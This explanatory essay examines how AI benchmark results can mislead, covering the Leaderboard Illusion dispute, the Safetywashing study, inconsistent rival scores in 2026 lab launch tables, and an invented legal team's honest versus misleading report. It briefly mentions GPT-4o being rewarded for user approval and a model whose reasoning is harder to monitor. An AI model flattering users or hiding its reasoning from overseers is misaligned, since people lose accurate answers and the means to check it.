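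"The Leaderboard Illusion" doesn't establish how much Meta gained from private testing, because the private scores weren't available. It estimates the possible effect with simulations, but its results are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In a small real experiment, two identical copies of a model got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097.

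LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gains depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It adds that this gain shrinks to zero as new visitors vote on the released model, and that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

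Both sides are right about the identical copies. Each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. But a developer who publishes the higher rating still benefits from it. With the same standard error, the best of 27 equally good versions would be overrated by about 22 points on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible with more votes. So the disagreement over luck is mostly about how many votes each version gets before the developer chooses one.

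New votes remove the luck, but not a version's real advantage with Arena voters. According to The Decoder, LMArena argued that it is a good thing if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable if the developer claims only that people prefer the model's answers. The advantage doesn't support a claim that the model is more accurate, as OpenAI learned when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' approval.

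Singh and colleagues have some evidence that doing well on the Arena is a fairly specific skill. They fine-tuned models on data mixtures in which the share of Arena data ranged from 0% to 70%. Across that range, the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to human voters.

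Neither side is neutral, since several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMArena says that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests that the existing rules were less clear. For developers that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it also promised to label the released model's rating "provisional" until the model collected 2,000 new votes.

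### General ability under a specific name

Suppose the contract team replaces its base model with a larger one, and scores rise by 6 points on distant clauses, single clauses and everything else. The team could accurately report that the assistant is now better at distant clauses, but it would mislead readers if it presented this as the result of work on distant clauses.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for the same problem in AI safety research. The title refers to presenting general capability improvements as safety improvements. For example, if an honesty benchmark mostly measures general capability, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model and then report progress on honesty.

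They first calculated a capabilities score for 26 chat models. They rescaled the models' results on 12 general benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so that each benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A model's capabilities score is its position on the first principal component of these results, which captured 70.8% of the variance. Among the models they list, scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

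Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Some of their results were:

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities |
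|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
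| GCG attacks | Resists computer-generated text designed to make it obey harmful requests | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. Scores on many benchmarks also correlated strongly with the amount of computation used in training, at 83.1% for TruthfulQA. Where the correlation with general capability was strongly negative, more capable models did worse, so a company couldn't raise those scores just by building a bigger model.

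Two parts of one benchmark can correlate very differently with general capabilities. BBQ tests for social bias with ambiguous questions, and scores on these had a correlation of −37.3%. For comparison, it also includes questions whose answer is clear from the text, and scores on these had a correlation of 76.8%. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has nonetheless reported results on the clear questions as a safety measure.

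The way a test is scored can also make a gain in accuracy look like a gain in calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time and always states 80% confidence. Its calibration is worse, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10. In Ren and colleagues' data, Brier scores on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that compares only confidence with accuracy had a 20.1% correlation.

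Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark with a low correlation can still be a bad one. For example, a safety test graded by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. A high correlation suggests that the property, which may still be important, will improve as models become more capable, and they argue that safety researchers should then work on something else.

With only 26 models, the correlations are also imprecise. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 33.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about −6% to 64%, so the true value could be above or below the 40% threshold. The correlations can also change over time, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. ANLI, a set of language questions written to fool models of its time, may once have measured something separate, but its correlation is now 81.5%. Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again whenever training methods change.

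As with other benchmarks, these correlations across models don't show the effect of a single change. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can avoid confusion by keeping the model fixed, but they have seen later researchers drop such precautions once a benchmark became popular.

### Comparisons between different set-ups

In early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within a week. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) objects that the companies' benchmark tables look like controlled comparisons but combine scores from different sources. A new model is often freshly tested with the latest harness and the highest reasoning effort, while its rivals' scores may be older or come from lower-effort runs. Marie does not object to quoting a rival's published score if the source is named and the conditions are the same.

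The laboratories' own pages support the criticism. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* both include results for two older models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AutomationBench tests office tasks, OSWorld 2.0 tests the use of a computer, and DeepSWE tests long programming tasks:

| Older model and benchmark | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
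| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Opus 5, DeepSWE | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSWE | 72.7% | 73.0% |

Meta's and OpenAI's AutomationBench scores for Opus 5 are so far apart that the two companies must have used different versions, set-ups or scoring. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% in Meta's table, about level with Opus 5, while GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's, 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5. Comparing each new model with the older Opus 5 suggests that Astra is the better of the two, even though Muse Spark's score is higher.

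The tables give nearly the same DeepSWE scores, probably because the benchmark has a public leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard runs every model four times in the same harness, and Marie reports that Meta took its rivals' scores from there.

Meta's table also compares the models at different reasoning settings, with Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" effort and its predecessor, version 1.2, at the lower "xhigh". The DeepSWE score rose from 55.0% to 75.4% between the two, but some of that gain may come from letting the new model think for longer. Customers couldn't use "max" at launch because Meta was still testing its safety, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*.

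The largest published effect of a harness that week was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that score and a score of 62.7% with the standard harness. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The harness used for the 99.9% score also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

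OpenAI argues in a footnote to the Astra release that the two settings it enabled match real use better and don't specifically target the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the same settings greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results. For customers who use those settings, 99.9% may well be the more relevant score. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The footnote mentions the changed harness only for Astra, so it is unclear which harness produced the far lower score in the table for GPT-5.6 Sol. A headline in The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the effect of the changed harness, since Astra scored 62.7% without it.

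OpenAI's page discloses other choices in its notes. Each score is the highest at any reasoning effort, so a customer who uses one setting may not get the best score on every row. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code that maintainers would accept.

The page does include several results on which Astra lost. For example, Astra scored 57.2% on the general-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The page also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta reduced the usual bias for an earlier model by giving each rival the better of two scores, the one the rival had published and the one Meta got when it tried to reproduce that result.

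### Why product teams publish standard scores

People launching a product often can't wait for a perfect test. Suppose the invented company has promised customers a new assistant in three weeks, but its lawyers need five weeks to finish the distant-clause questions. The product manager also has a target of raising the overall benchmark score from 71 to 73 by the end of the quarter. The public benchmarks take an afternoon to run, and everyone in the company already knows what a score of 73 means.

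The target makes matters worse because it gives the team a reason to choose changes that raise the overall score over changes that help customers. Lambert (2026) also observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer playbook for improving scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks. The company could instead set the target on the distant-clause test and limit how much routine accuracy may fall. Even then, it should keep some questions hidden from the engineers.

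If the regression suite shows no damage, the company can release the assistant on time without the missing test. It can announce that it trained the model on questions about distant clauses but hasn't finished measuring the effect. That is less exciting than a number, but customers will learn what to check for themselves.

Companies also have good reasons to publish standard benchmark scores. Buyers want to compare products from different companies, and Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that external scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. OpenAI uses benchmarks to track progress and inform safety and release decisions. A stable public score can reassure customers that a narrow fine-tune hasn't caused widespread damage, if the benchmark covers something they care about.

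Outsiders can also rerun a public test, which they can't do with a private one such as "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on that test and its predecessor 68.5%, but Ganhotra notes that it disclosed nothing about how it had built or checked the test. The contract team has a similar problem because its customers' leases are confidential. It could publish its grading rules and 20 invented sample questions, and report the public benchmarks alongside its own test without presenting the two as measures of the same thing.

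### One set of results, two reports

Suppose the contract team has finished its tests. It wrote 400 distant-clause questions, each about a different contract. Half the contracts are leases, and the rest are supply and service agreements. The table compares a good report of the invented results with a misleading one. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| | Good report | Misleading report |
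|---|---|---|
| Change | Fine-tuning on 3,000 questions about leases; same prompt, tools and reasoning effort | "Trained on thousands of expert legal examples" |
| Capability | Answering questions that depend on two clauses at least ten pages apart | "Advanced legal reasoning" |
| Prediction, written before testing | Distant-clause accuracy rises by at least 4 points; controls stay within 3 points | Not mentioned |
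| Targeted result | 60% to 66%, a gain of 6 points (2 to 10) | "15% better at complex contracts" |
| By contract type | Leases: 60% to 69% (gain of 4 to 14). Others: 60% to 63% (between a loss of 3 and a gain of 9) | Not mentioned |
| Controls | Two clauses close together: +1. One clause in a long contract: +1. One clause in a short contract: 0. Gain specific to distant clauses: 4 points (−4 to 12), so not established | Not mentioned |
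| Regressions | Routine questions: 99.0% to 98.5% (between a loss of 1.7 and a gain of 0.7). Questions the contract doesn't answer: 88% to 79% (loss of 2 to 16) | "98.5% accuracy on everyday questions" |
| Public benchmarks | Ran 20; one science test rose by 3.7 points, which could easily be luck; the average didn't change | "Major gains in scientific reasoning" |
| Rival product | Scored 63%, but at low reasoning effort, so not comparable with our result at high effort | "Outperforms the leading rival" |
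| Not tested | Long conversations, scanned pages, and whether a new sentence in the old version's prompt would work as well | Not mentioned |
| Decision | Hold the release and add training examples in which the contract doesn't answer the question | "Available today" |

Most of the misleading claims are based on correct numbers. The "15%" is the relative gain on leases, from 60% to 69%, but the team reported it for all complex contracts. The 98.5% is also accurate, but reporting it this way hides a small fall. The science result is the best of 20, and the rival that lost was tested under worse conditions.

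The most harmful omission is the fall in accuracy from 88% to 79% on questions that the contract doesn't answer. The new version got 12 questions wrong that the old one had got right, and corrected only three of the old version's errors. The release still passed every threshold in the team's plan because none covered these questions. A tenant whose lease says nothing about subletting could now get a confident answer based on a clause about something else.
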